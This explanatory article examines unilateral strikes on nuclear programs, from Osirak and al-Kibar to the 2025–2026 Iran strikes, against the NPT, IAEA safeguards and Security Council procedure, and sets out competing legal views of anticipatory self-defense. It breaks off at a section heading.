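# Unilateral military strikes on nuclear programs in place of collective enforcement

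## How nuclear violations are meant to be enforced

A unilateral strike on a nuclear program is an attack by one state, or a few acting together, on another state's nuclear facilities without authorization from the United Nations Security Council. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in the war that began in February 2026.

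By then, states had spent decades building a procedure for handling nuclear violations. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programs, look for violations. The Agency's governing board rules on them, and the Security Council decides how to respond. Sanctions or force that the Council decides on behalf of all UN members are called collective enforcement. A state that bombs a reactor on its own judgment is using self-help instead.

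### The treaty bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968 divides its members into two classes. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are nuclear-weapon states because they had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member promises never to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them (Article II), and to accept IAEA inspection of all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities (Article III). In exchange, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, with access to equipment, materials and know-how from other members. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over weapons or help others make them (Article I), and all members promise to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament (Article VI).

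The treaty's eleven articles contain no penalty for breaking it. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests, though it has to tell the Security Council what those events are. The treaty binds only states that join, and Israel, India and Pakistan never did. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA's agreements with those three countries cover only specified items, and in the five nuclear-weapon states it checks only selected facilities. Full inspection therefore applies only to states without nuclear weapons. Israel, a non-member, took part in the strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran, which had all joined the treaty.

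### Two routes to bomb material

The bargain is hard to police because much of the equipment that supports a nuclear power industry can also yield material for a bomb.

One route to a nuclear weapon uses enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only 0.72 percent U-235, the isotope that splits easily, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit. Nearly all the rest is U-238. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. Uranium with 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched, and weapons usually use about 90 percent. Countries usually enrich uranium with centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter U-235 from the heavier U-238. According to *Uranium Enrichment* (2021), by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a country that has mastered centrifuges can arrange them to make either reactor fuel or weapon-grade uranium, 25 kilograms of which is enough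 for a weapon.

The other route is to make plutonium in a reactor. When U-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron, nuclear reactions turn it into plutonium. IEER's *Fissile Material Basics* notes that essentially every reactor produces plutonium this way, but it can't be used in a weapon until a reprocessing plant chemically separates it from the spent fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* rates that separation as easier than enrichment because it involves two different elements rather than two isotopes of the same one. However, the spent fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling. The Israeli strikes on Iraq and Syria hit reactors, an early stage of the plutonium route, while the main concern in Iran was enrichment.

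The IAEA uses safeguards to keep both routes closed. Inspectors compare a state's accounts of its nuclear material with what they find on site, and rely on cameras and seals between visits. They work to a threshold called the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of making a bomb could not be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the current values as 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium.

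Inspectors look for diversion, which Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, defines as using material under a peaceful-use commitment for a purpose the agreement prohibits. Carlson argues that diversion has to include the use of material the state never declared. Otherwise a government could escape the ban on weapons by hiding its uranium. The stated objective of safeguards is "timely detection", so they can give other states warning of a diversion but cannot physically prevent one.

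### From the inspectors to the Security Council

What happens after a warning is the subject of Article XII.C of the Statute of the IAEA, the Agency's founding treaty of 1956. The steps are these:

1. The inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General, who heads the Agency's staff.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors (the Board), the 35 states that run the Agency.
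3. The Board decides whether noncompliance has occurred. If it finds that it has, it calls on the state to remedy the matter "forthwith".
4. The Board reports the noncompliance to all IAEA members, to the Security Council and to the UN General Assembly. This report is the referral.
5. If the state does not put things right within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off nuclear assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment.

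The finding of non-compliance leaves the most room for judgment. Carlson notes that states have never agreed on definitions of "diversion" or "non-compliance", and interprets non-compliance as a material breach, one that goes to the purpose of the agreement. The Board can act without proof that a state is building a bomb, which the diplomats who drafted the standard safeguards agreement thought unlikely ever to turn up. Paragraph 19 of the agreement lets the Board act when the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". A flat refusal to cooperate can be enough. But the Board made no finding against South Korea (in 2004) or Egypt (in 2005–8), although it judged their failures to declare nuclear material or activities to be very serious. By 2022 it had reported six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

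Published accounts conflict on how many votes a finding of noncompliance needs. Under Article VI.E of the Statute, each Board member has one vote, and the Board decides by a simple majority of those present and voting, except on the budget and any other categories of question it chooses to add, which need two-thirds. IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* lists the two-thirds matters, which include appointing the Director General and changing the rules themselves, but not finding noncompliance. The rules also count members that abstain as not voting. IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005) shows that the Board found Iran in noncompliance on 24 September 2005 by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. Those 22 votes would have fallen short of two-thirds of the whole Board.

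No state has a veto on the IAEA Board of Governors. The board referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026 over the opposition of Russia and China, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

The Statute requires referral ("The Board shall report"), but the Board has treated the timing as its own choice. It found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005 but did not report it until 2006. It found Iran in noncompliance again on 12 June 2025, and paragraph 6 of its resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), left the "timing and content" of the report for later. In a joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four governments behind the eventual referral (France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United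 States) called reporting mandatory and said that the Board had deferred it at one meeting after another to give Iran time to change course. The referral came almost fifteen months after the June 2025 finding. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) noted that it was Iran's first in twenty years.

The Agency's own penalties are limited. Beyond the measures in the last step above, it can only suspend a persistent violator's membership rights, which requires a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, where all IAEA members sit. The article refers throughout to a "recipient State", and its penalties suit a country that got its reactor and fuel through the Agency, so a state that builds its own centrifuges has little to return. The IAEA has inspectors but no troops, and its Statute requires it to work "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States".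 It depends for coercion on the Security Council, which the Statute names as the organ with the main responsibility for peace and security.

### What the Council may do

The United Nations Charter gives the Council fifteen members. The General Assembly elects ten of them for two-year terms. The other five are permanent, and they are the five states that the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states.

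Chapter VII of the Charter sets out the Council's coercive powers. The Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It may then call on the parties to accept provisional measures (Article 40) or order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport links and diplomatic relations (Article 41). If it considers that measures short of force would be or have proved inadequate, it may use air, sea or land forces (Article 42). All UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions (Article 25). Because a threat to the peace is enough to invoke Chapter VII, the Council can act before a state has built a weapon.

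The UN Security Council has no army. Article 43 of the UN Charter calls for members to make forces available to the Council through special agreements, but no member has ever concluded one. When the Council decides to use force, it authorizes willing states to use their own militaries.

A decision under Chapter VII requires nine votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Any of the five can block a decision by voting against it, but by long practice an abstention does not count as a veto. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto measures against itself or its allies.

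The Council has both acted and deadlocked on Iran. According to the Arms Control Association, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities after the 2006 referral, and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when Iran did not. It suspended the sanctions under a nuclear deal in 2015, and they came back into force in September 2025. On 17 September 2026, eight days after the new referral, Russia and China vetoed a US proposal to keep a panel of experts monitoring those sanctions. Eleven members had voted for it, two more than the minimum, according to the Associated Press in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The veto left the sanctions in place, but the Council lost independent reporting on who was breaking them.

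### Force without the Council

The Charter leaves states little room to act outside this procedure. Article 2(4) requires members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence, and the preamble of the NPT repeats the rule. Even a regional alliance needs the Council's authorization before it takes enforcement action (Article 53).

Article 51 of the UN Charter is the exception for states acting on their own. It preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs against a Member of the United Nations". A state using this right must report to the Security Council immediately, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. Nothing in the Charter, the NPT or the IAEA Statute makes a noncompliance finding a ground for one state to use force against another.

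Much of the argument over nuclear strikes concerns timing. A preemptive strike is meant to stop an enemy attack believed to be imminent, as when bombers stand fueled and armed on a runway. A preventive strike is meant to stop a danger that may arise later, such as a reactor that could in some years yield plutonium for a bomb. Preemption relies on evidence of what an enemy is doing now, while prevention relies on a forecast of what a government will be able and willing to do years ahead, which is much easier to get wrong. Lawyers disagree about how far Article 51 permits either, but preemption is easier to defend. Governments often describe preventive attacks as preemptive.

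All four attacks came before the procedure in Article XII.C was complete. Israel struck Iraq and Syria before either state had been found in noncompliance; Carlson dates those findings to 1991 and 2011. In 2025, Israel began bombing Iran the day after the Board found it in noncompliance, a sequence that Al-Monitor's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) also describes. The Board had reported Iran to the Security Council once before, in 2006, but it had not yet referred the new finding when either attack on Iran began.

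| Case | Date | Attacker | Target | Finding or referral before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq 1981 | 7 June 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor, near Baghdad | Neither |
| Syria 2007 | 6 September 2007 | Israel | Reactor at al-Kibar, in the east of the country | Neither |
| Iran 2025 | From 13 June 2025 | Israel, then the United States | Enrichment plants and other nuclear sites | Finding on 12 June 2025; no referral of it |
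| Iran 2026 | From 28 February 2026 | Israel and the United States | Nuclear facilities, within a wider war | Finding of June 2025; referral only on 9 September 2026 |

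## Three positions on striking without the Security Council

Almost everyone in this dispute wants fewer nuclear-armed states, but they disagree about who may use force when inspection and diplomacy seem to be failing. Some would let a threatened state attack on its own judgment. Others would let only the Security Council authorize force, even when its permanent members deadlock. A third group wants suspect governments to fear an attack, hoping that nobody will have to launch one.

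### Strike when the Council cannot act

The Government of Israel's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981) contains the classic case for self-help. In it, Israel's ambassador forwarded to the Security Council the public explanation that Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government issued that day, one day after Israeli aircraft bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. The explanation includes the pledge that became the Begin doctrine: "Under no circumstances will we allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction" for use against Israelis.

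The explanation led to that pledge in four steps. Israel had learned, from sources it considered beyond doubt, that Iraq had designed the reactor to make bombs. Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, had announced that Israel was the target. The reactor would start up in early July or early September. Once it was running, bombing it would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad, so no Israeli government could order the bombing, and Israel would have to watch Iraq produce bombs.

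The explanation did not mention the Council, the IAEA or the NPT. Begin's version of the doctrine therefore depends only on what an enemy is building, whether or not the Council has failed, and Israel decides both who counts as an enemy and what the project is for. At a press conference that week, Begin promised to destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it. According to JTA's *Israel raid becomes tangled in election campaign politics*, he said Israel would do the same in any Arab country whose nuclear plants it judged able to arm an attack on it, and joked about dealing with Libya "another time". Time's *Attack* quotes him as saying that Israel had "nothing to apologize for". In December, in Begin (1981), *Text of Begin's Statement*, he called the raid "an act of national self-defense in the most lofty sense of the concept". Later Israeli leaders kept the doctrine, which Regev's *Striking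 Osirak* sums up as a refusal to sit idly by while an avowed enemy develops nuclear weapons.

People questioned some of the 1981 reasoning at once. In a letter held in the archive of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, one writer disputed the remark attributed to Saddam Hussein, having traced the Iraqi text and found that it described what "the Zionist entity" feared about the reactor, not what Iraq intended to do with it. Mordechai Gur, a former Israeli chief of staff who spoke for the opposition Labor Party, called the raid self-defense. But he told reporters that the reactor was further from completion than Begin had suggested and that the raid could have waited until after the election on 30 June. Labor's leader, Shimon Peres, had written to Begin in May urging him not to go ahead and warning that Israel "would become isolated and lay herself open to similar attacks". Peres later said he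 had objected only to the date, and that France's new president should have had a chance to change the policy of selling nuclear material to Iraq. The right to strike had support across party lines in Israel, but people disagreed about the timing.

Timing matters so much because an attacker has a limited period in which to strike. A reactor that has never run contains almost none of the radioactive waste that makes bombing a working one so dangerous. The chance to bomb it with tolerable harm to civilians therefore ends when it starts up, on a date the attacker can estimate. Start-up creates no such deadline for an enrichment plant, since uranium that has never been in a reactor is only weakly radioactive. The chance to strike the plant ends when the owner moves the centrifuges underground or spreads them over several sites. Feinstein and Slaughter (2004) note in *A Duty to Prevent* that governments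 took such precautions after the Osirak raid, putting many facilities in deep bunkers. The collective procedure takes little account of either deadline, as the long wait for Iran's referral showed.

This is a good argument for acting early, but an early attacker has less evidence. A reactor that has not started has not made any plutonium, so the case against it has to rest on its design and on what its owners are thought to want. Each successful raid also tends to strengthen the argument for acting early, because it gives the next suspect a reason to bury its plants deeper, which shortens the time in which anyone could hit them from the air.

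Defenders of self-help also argue that when a strike keeps a reckless government from getting a bomb, all of that government's neighbors are safer, but only the attacker risks its pilots and faces punishment. After the 1981 raid, the Security Council condemned Israel, and the IAEA suspended technical assistance to Israel. Begin opened his December statement by complaining that the United States had punished Israel three times in six months. On this view, a state that expects others to free-ride on its strike has little reason to wait for their permission. In September 2025 the senior US diplomat at the IAEA, Howard Solomon, defended that year's attacks partly in these terms, citing a "grave and growing threat to Israel and the region" from Iran's enrichment.

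The problem with this argument is that other states also bear the burdens of a strike. Neighbors may face fallout or retaliation, and if inspectors lose access, every state that relied on their reports knows less. The same observation about burdens can support the opposite conclusion. Feinstein and Slaughter, writing while the United States was occupying Iraq largely on its own, saw the burden as a reason for states to act together.

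Lee Feinstein and Anne-Marie Slaughter's essay is the most developed attempt to fit strikes without the Security Council into a system of rules. Feinstein was then at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, and Slaughter was a dean at Princeton. They started from the "responsibility to protect", a principle that an international commission had proposed in 2001, under which outsiders may step in when a state fails to protect its own people from mass killing. They proposed a companion principle that states have a collective duty to prevent governments "without internal checks on their power" from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The duty covers these governments because a closed society can hide a program until it is too late to stop. It would apply to North Korea but not, for practical reasons, to China.

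Most of what they recommended was not military. The list included security guarantees, economic incentives, targeted sanctions, the interception of shipments and the prosecution of individual leaders. Their chief legal innovation was to shift the burden of proof from the states that harbor suspicions to the state under suspicion. When it came to force, they set out an order of authority:

1. The Security Council comes first, because its approval carries "unmatched legitimacy".
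2. If the Council is paralyzed, the regional organization most exposed to the threat may decide.
3. After that comes another regional organization, such as NATO, that is less directly involved but has enough members for serious debate.
4. A single state or an ad hoc coalition may act only once the others have been "tried in good faith".

An attacker would also have to exhaust peaceful alternatives, unless these were plainly futile, and keep the attack as small and short as its aim allowed. It would have to weigh the chance of success against the chance of making matters worse.

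Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria fail this test at the first step, since Israel took neither reactor to the Council beforehand. The middle steps would hardly have helped Israel, because the regional body most exposed to an Iraqi or Syrian bomb was the Arab League, to which Iraq and Syria belonged and Israel did not. A state in Israel's position in effect has only two of the four steps available, going to the Council and then acting alone.

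The essay's position also differs from the Bush administration's policy, though the two are easy to confuse. In 2002 the administration announced that the United States would "if necessary, act preemptively", and critics at once called the doctrine dangerous and destabilizing (Steinberg 2005, *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy*). Feinstein and Slaughter agreed with the critics that no state should decide alone. But they thought the doctrine's biggest problem might be that it did not go far enough, because proof of an imminent threat is so rare that a rule requiring it would seldom permit action in time.

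### Leave force to the Council

Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister who had co-chaired the 2001 commission, objected to their proposal in *Uneasy Bedfellows* (Evans 2004). His first complaint was that it focuses on what governments are instead of what they do. It would let outsiders intervene on the strength of a ruler's character, record and stated intentions, when the invasion of Iraq had just shown how wrong governments can be about weapons. Evans did not rule out force against a threat that was not yet imminent, but he wanted credible evidence of both capacity and intent. The more distant the threat and the weaker the evidence, he argued, the more multilateral support an attack needs. Regional bodies could act too, but always with the Council's support, "even if only after the event". His most serious concern was that allowing force so broadly could destroy support for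 the responsibility to protect, under which the commission had allowed military action only against large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing.

The two sides also disagreed about whether to treat all countries equally. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, had said of inspections in Iran, "We treat Iran exactly as we treat all other member states." Feinstein and Slaughter quoted this as an example of what was wrong with the system, which in their view treated North Korea as if it were Norway. Evans thought the law should treat the two alike, because countries will only accept rules that apply to everyone. He preferred to tighten the rules for all countries, with stricter limits on enrichment and reprocessing, no "painless withdrawal" from the NPT, a treaty to stop the production of bomb material, and real disarmament by the states that already have the bomb.

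Others reached a similar view on ethical grounds. *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, argues that preventive war can be justified only inside an institution whose rules protect weak countries from unjustified attack. *The duty to prevent*, an essay on Slaughter's website written after US forces had failed to find the Iraqi weapons, compares a government planning an intervention to police who need a warrant before they search a house. It also insists that the Council has a duty to stop undemocratic governments from getting such weapons. None of these writers is a pacifist. They object to a state deciding for itself to use force, which the Council can authorize even before a bomb exists.

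Their second argument concerns nuclear inspection. A state that accepts safeguards tells foreigners where its nuclear material is, how much there is and how its plants are laid out. It has less reason to share this information if an enemy may use it to choose targets. On this view, states let inspectors in on the understanding that nobody will bomb the sites being inspected. The Council took up the idea in 1981, when it called the Osirak raid a "serious threat to the entire IAEA safeguards regime". According to the Council's record of that debate, a delegate whose country had relations with both Israel and Iraq spoke of a longer-term threat to "the fragile structures of international life".

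The IAEA's members then tried to put the understanding into words. In September 1985 their annual General Conference adopted the resolution *Protection of Nuclear Installations Devoted to Peaceful Purposes Against Armed Attacks*. It declares that "any armed attack on and threat against nuclear facilities devoted to peaceful purposes" violates the principles of the Charter, international law and the Agency's Statute. It adds that countries developing nuclear energy "need assurances" against such attacks. At the same meeting, according to the IAEA's record, Finland's delegate spoke for the five Nordic countries and called attacks on safeguarded peaceful facilities "absolutely unacceptable".

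The 1985 text gives less protection than it seems to. It urges members to work for the "prompt adoption of binding international rules" against such attacks, which suggests that the Conference did not think its own words were enough. It also covers only facilities devoted to peaceful purposes, and Israel's central argument about Osirak was that the reactor was not peaceful.

Five years later, Iran proposed a stronger text. The IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Second Plenary Meeting* (1990) shows that delegates agreed on the principle but soon disagreed over the details. Iran's draft protected "safeguarded" facilities. India, whose plants were mostly outside safeguards, wanted "peaceful" instead, arguing that a radioactive release would be just as dangerous either way. Egypt replied that all non-military plants ought to be under safeguards, and the Conference rejected India's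 wording by 55 votes to 10. Italy's delegate asked when a building site becomes a nuclear facility. Iraq voted for the resolution but objected to its mention of facilities "under construction", because safeguards experts used "nuclear facility" in a narrower sense.

The resolution passed by 46 votes to 7, with 28 abstentions. Argentina and Brazil, which had sponsored earlier texts, voted against it, as did France, Japan and the United States. Four of the five Nordic countries abstained. The US delegate, Richard Kennedy, said that the Agency had "neither the competence nor the mandate" to discuss the subject, and that it belonged in the Security Council or the Conference on Disarmament, the treaty-negotiating forum in Geneva. West Germany gave much the same reason for abstaining. The argument was reasonable, but it sent the question to one body where the United States has a veto and another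 that works by consensus. The IAEA's *Measures to strengthen international co-operation in matters relating to nuclear safety* (1991) reported that the Geneva conference had re-established an ad hoc committee that January. The conference never produced a treaty banning such attacks.

When the IAEA General Conference returned to the subject in 2009, it adopted a weaker decision. *Prohibition of armed attack or threat of attack against nuclear installations* (2009) "noted" the resolutions of 1985 and 1990 and recorded that members had held a thorough discussion, but it contained no prohibition of its own.

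Iran built on these texts after the attacks of June 2025. In Najafi (2025), *Statement by H.E. Najafi on "Prohibition of All Forms of Attacks"*, its ambassador, Reza Najafi, asked the General Conference that September to adopt a new resolution. He argued that if governments could bomb inspected plants without consequences, the safeguards system would become "a list of military targets" and states would turn to secrecy. He ended by warning that Iran could not consider itself bound by obligations that others had abandoned.

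Najafi's speech was the clearest official statement of the bargain argument, and it came from a government with an obvious stake in it. Najafi called the bombed facilities "verified by the Agency for their exclusively peaceful nature", three months after the Board had found Iran in noncompliance. The ambassador also claimed that earlier decisions had affirmed an "absolute prohibition", which is more than the 2009 text supports. The principle may be sound despite these flaws in Najafi's case for it. However, the speech did not settle the hardest case, where inspectors visit a plant but cannot vouch for everything its owner is doing, and it is unclear what protection the plant deserves.

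Iran never put the draft to a vote. It had the backing of China, Russia, Belarus, Nicaragua and Venezuela, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran withdraws draft resolution to ban attacks on nuclear facilities* (2025), and provided that safeguarded facilities "shall not be subject to any kind of attack or threat of attack". It also condemned the June strikes, which made it harder for friends of the United States to support. Western diplomats told the Associated Press that Washington had lobbied heavily against the draft and had raised the possibility of cutting its funding to the IAEA if the text passed and the Agency moved to curtail Israel's rights. On 18 September, Najafi postponed the matter until the following year, saying that many members had complained of US intimidation. Naharnet's *Iran withdraws resolution banning attacks on nuclear sites following US pressure* (2025) quotes Solomon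 as saying that the draft distorted international law and would have been "overwhelmingly defeated". Without a vote, it is impossible to know whether he was right, but the reported warning about IAEA funding suggests that Washington may have been less confident of the outcome.

Russia's mission in Vienna said that delegates at the next conference, in September 2026, failed to agree on any of the five resolutions they traditionally pass, including the one on safeguards, according to RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). Iran asked for a "zero-tolerance policy" on attacks, according to *Iran calls for 'zero-tolerance' policy on attacks against nuclear facilities at IAEA* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. Fourteen of the IAEA's roughly 180 members, including China and Russia, joined Iran in declaring that safeguarded plants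 must never be targets, as Press TV's *15 nations reject attacks, threats against safeguarded nuclear facilities* (2026) reported.

The Agency's leaders have objected to strikes more firmly than its members have, though they had no power to do more. ElBaradei said in 2008 that Israel's attack on Syria had undermined verification, and he also criticized governments that had kept their intelligence about the reactor from the inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the Director General in 2025, said on the day Israel began bombing Iran that nobody should attack nuclear facilities under any circumstances. In Grossi (2025), *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, he recalled that he had briefed both the Board and the Security Council in detail on the June attacks.

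The weakness of this position is that it asks a frightened state to rely on a Council that any one of five governments can block. Evans's tougher rules would help only if somebody enforced them. Feinstein and Slaughter argued that divisions in the Council give suspect states time to advance their programs and leave others "to take matters into their own hands", which damages the UN further.

### Keep the threat but avoid the strike

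Feinstein and Slaughter also made the case for a middle course. "Keeping force on the table", they wrote, is often critical to making diplomacy work, and may be especially necessary for inspecting a closed society. Inspectors cannot force their way into a site, and a government with something to hide will obstruct them as long as it risks little by doing so. A believable threat of attack raises that risk.

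On this view, a state that threatens to strike alone also helps the Council to act. A member that dislikes sanctions may still prefer them to a war, so if it expects a war otherwise, it has a reason to vote for sanctions or tougher inspections.

Iraq in 2002 and 2003 is the main evidence. Feinstein and Slaughter write that UN inspections there had stopped working once Baghdad divided the Council. With a US invasion in prospect, the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441, inspectors returned, and Iraq "grudgingly cooperated". By March 2003, France, Germany and Russia were proposing to blanket the country with inspectors as an alternative to war. Feinstein and Slaughter concluded that intrusive inspections, backed by a united Council and a threat of force, may have worked better than people thought. Iraq faced the threat and a united Council at the same time, so the episode cannot show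 how much each contributed.

The Iraq case also supplies the best reply. The United States and Britain invaded while the inspectors were still asking for more time, and found no stockpiles. A threat persuades only if the other side believes that giving in will keep it safe. Once attacked, the target has lost what it was cooperating to protect, and other governments may conclude that cooperating will not keep them safe. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA after the June 2025 strikes. The Arms Control Association reports that by September 2026 Iranian officials were offering to resume inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic deal. The strikes did not unite the Council either. Russia and China opposed that month's referral, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) judged UN penalties unlikely because both hold a veto. They might well have opposed the referral without any bombing,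 so their opposition is only weak evidence against the theory.

People who favor threats argue that a state that never carries them out will eventually stop being believed. Begin's promise to bomb a rebuilt Iraqi reactor was convincing because he had just bombed the first one. But a strike that makes the next threat more credible also gives the target less reason to let inspectors stay. A government that wants both inspections and a credible threat has to convince its rival without carrying out a strike.

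The middle course has a legal problem too. The Charter forbids the threat of force as well as its use, and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) told Israel to refrain from both. The European Union avoided this problem in 2003 by listing force among its tools against proliferation only as a last resort and "in accordance with the UN Charter". But a threat that needs the Council's approval is credible only if the Council is expected to approve, and the reason for wanting a separate threat is that the Council is unreliable.

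### Where the positions part

Much of the quarrel is about values, such as how much risk a state must accept for the sake of common rules. The rest turns on four questions of law and fact:

- **Legality.** Does the right of self-defense cover an attack on a weapon that does not yet exist? If it does, the Begin doctrine needs no permission from the Council.
- **Effect on the program.** Do strikes delay a bomb, or do they persuade a government to build one faster and in secret? The closing-window argument is worth little if the window reopens somewhere deeper underground.
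- **Effect on inspection.** Do states stop cooperating with inspectors after an attack, as the bargain argument predicts, or does fear of another one make them more open?
- **Whether the Council had failed.** Had anyone given it a real chance to act before the bombs fell? Feinstein and Slaughter's last resort is available only to a state that has tried the Council first.

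## Whether self-defense covers a weapon that does not yet exist

The legal case for striking an unfinished weapon has five steps, and it fails if any one of them does:

1. Without authority from the Council, the strike has to count as self-defense.
2. A state may defend itself before the enemy's first blow.
3. A nuclear program can count as preparation for that blow, even without a finished weapon.
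4. Nothing short of force would have removed the danger.
5. The attacker used no more force than the danger required.

Most of the dispute is about how early a state may act and whether it still has other options. Some of Israel's defenders avoid the question of timing by arguing that Israel and Iran were already at war.

### The Caroline test

Discussion of this question usually starts with a border raid recounted in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* (Waxman, 2018). On the night of 29 December 1837, Canadian militia under British authority crossed the Niagara River to the American shore, set fire to the steamer Caroline and let the current carry it over the falls. American sympathizers had been using the boat to supply rebels fighting the Canadian government. The raid probably killed one American, and the quarrel over it brought Britain and the United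 States close to war. In 1842 the US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, and a British envoy, Lord Ashburton, agreed on the law and left their disagreement about the facts unresolved.

They agreed on Webster's rule. A government that uses force in self-defense must show a necessity that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and it must do nothing unreasonable or excessive. Lawyers usually take this to mean that the danger must be imminent, that only force can avert it, and that the response must be proportionate to it. Webster put the burden of proof on the government that had used force, whereas Feinstein and Slaughter would make the suspect state prove its innocence.

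The raid was a poor example of striking first, because the rebels had already occupied a piece of Canadian territory and shelled the mainland and passing ships. Craig Forcese, whose history of the affair Waxman was reviewing, sees the raid as an attempt to weaken an attack that was weeks old, and calls its later use as a precedent for anticipatory self-defense "astonishing". Waxman agrees, and admits to having made the same mistake. The precedent therefore rests more on Webster's words than on the militia's actions. Webster wrote them a century before the Charter, and whether they still apply depends on how one reads Article 51, which preserves an "inherent right" of self-defense but mentions only the case where an armed attack "occurs".

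### How close an attack must be

On the strict reading, a state may use force only after an armed attack has begun. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a German site on constitutional law, argues that Article 51 sets this limit to protect both the ban on force and the authority of the Council, and that it gives no right to preempt "an attack not in evidence". The rule is practical because other governments can see an armed attack but usually have to take a state's word for what its enemy was planning. Its drawback is that a single nuclear bomb could kill much of a small country's population before the country had any right to defend itself.

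The middle reading allows a state to strike first if an attack is imminent. Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law, finds broad agreement on this in *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), published online by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war center at the US military academy. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General also held, in the United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004), that a threatened state may act if the attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the response is proportionate. The panel opposed any reinterpretation of Article 51, but a strict reader would answer that applying "occurs" to an attack that has not occurred already reinterprets it.

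The panel wanted states with evidence of more distant threats to take it to the Council. Kirgis (2004), in *International Law and the Report of the High-Level U.N. Panel*, took this as a clear rejection of the 2002 US strategy of acting against threats "before they are fully formed". An article from the Hoover Institution, a US think tank, objected that the gravity and probability of a threat matter more than its imminence. It argued that no responsible official who knew that a rogue state was planning a nuclear strike would wait for the strike to become imminent. That is a fair criticism of a rule based only on timing. But governments that consider bombing a nuclear program seldom know that its owner plans to use the weapon, and at best they know that the owner may be building one.

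Under the broad reading, the test is whether a state is about to lose its last chance to defend itself. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, proposed this test in 2003 and applied it to Iran in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), three days after Israel's campaign began. The enemy must be irrevocably committed to attacking and capable of doing so, and the defender must be facing its last opportunity for an effective defense. If any of these conditions is missing, Schmitt classes the strike as preventive, and therefore unlawful without Security Council authorization. Eric Holder, then US attorney general, used similar language about windows of opportunity in 2012, but he was discussing individuals who threatened Americans, not states building weapons.

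Thomas Oakley, a retired US military lawyer, goes further in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026). He argues that Webster's test was about necessity all along and that imminence is only one sign of it. His version has three conditions:

- The enemy has threatened or committed an armed attack, or measures tantamount to one.
- Alternatives to force have failed or are impracticable.
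- Competent intelligence shows that force is needed now.

Oakley argues that building a weapon that could destroy another state begins to meet the requirement of an armed attack if the builder also intends to use it and is able to. He worries mainly about "strategic immunity", the point at which the enemy has become too strong to attack without unacceptable losses. He is willing to call a strike on these grounds preventive self-defense, which Schmitt's test is designed to exclude.

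These two versions differ on whether the last chance is to destroy the weapons program or to prevent an attack. A state may have only one more chance to bomb a plant before the centrifuges go underground, yet still have many chances to prevent the attack it fears, because the enemy would have to finish the weapon, decide to use it and accept the retaliation. Schmitt's requirement that the enemy be irrevocably committed to attacking is meant to keep these two kinds of last chance separate. If a lawyer drops that requirement, or finds it met too easily, a state gains the right to strike whenever a target is about to become harder to hit.

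### What Israel and the United States told the Council

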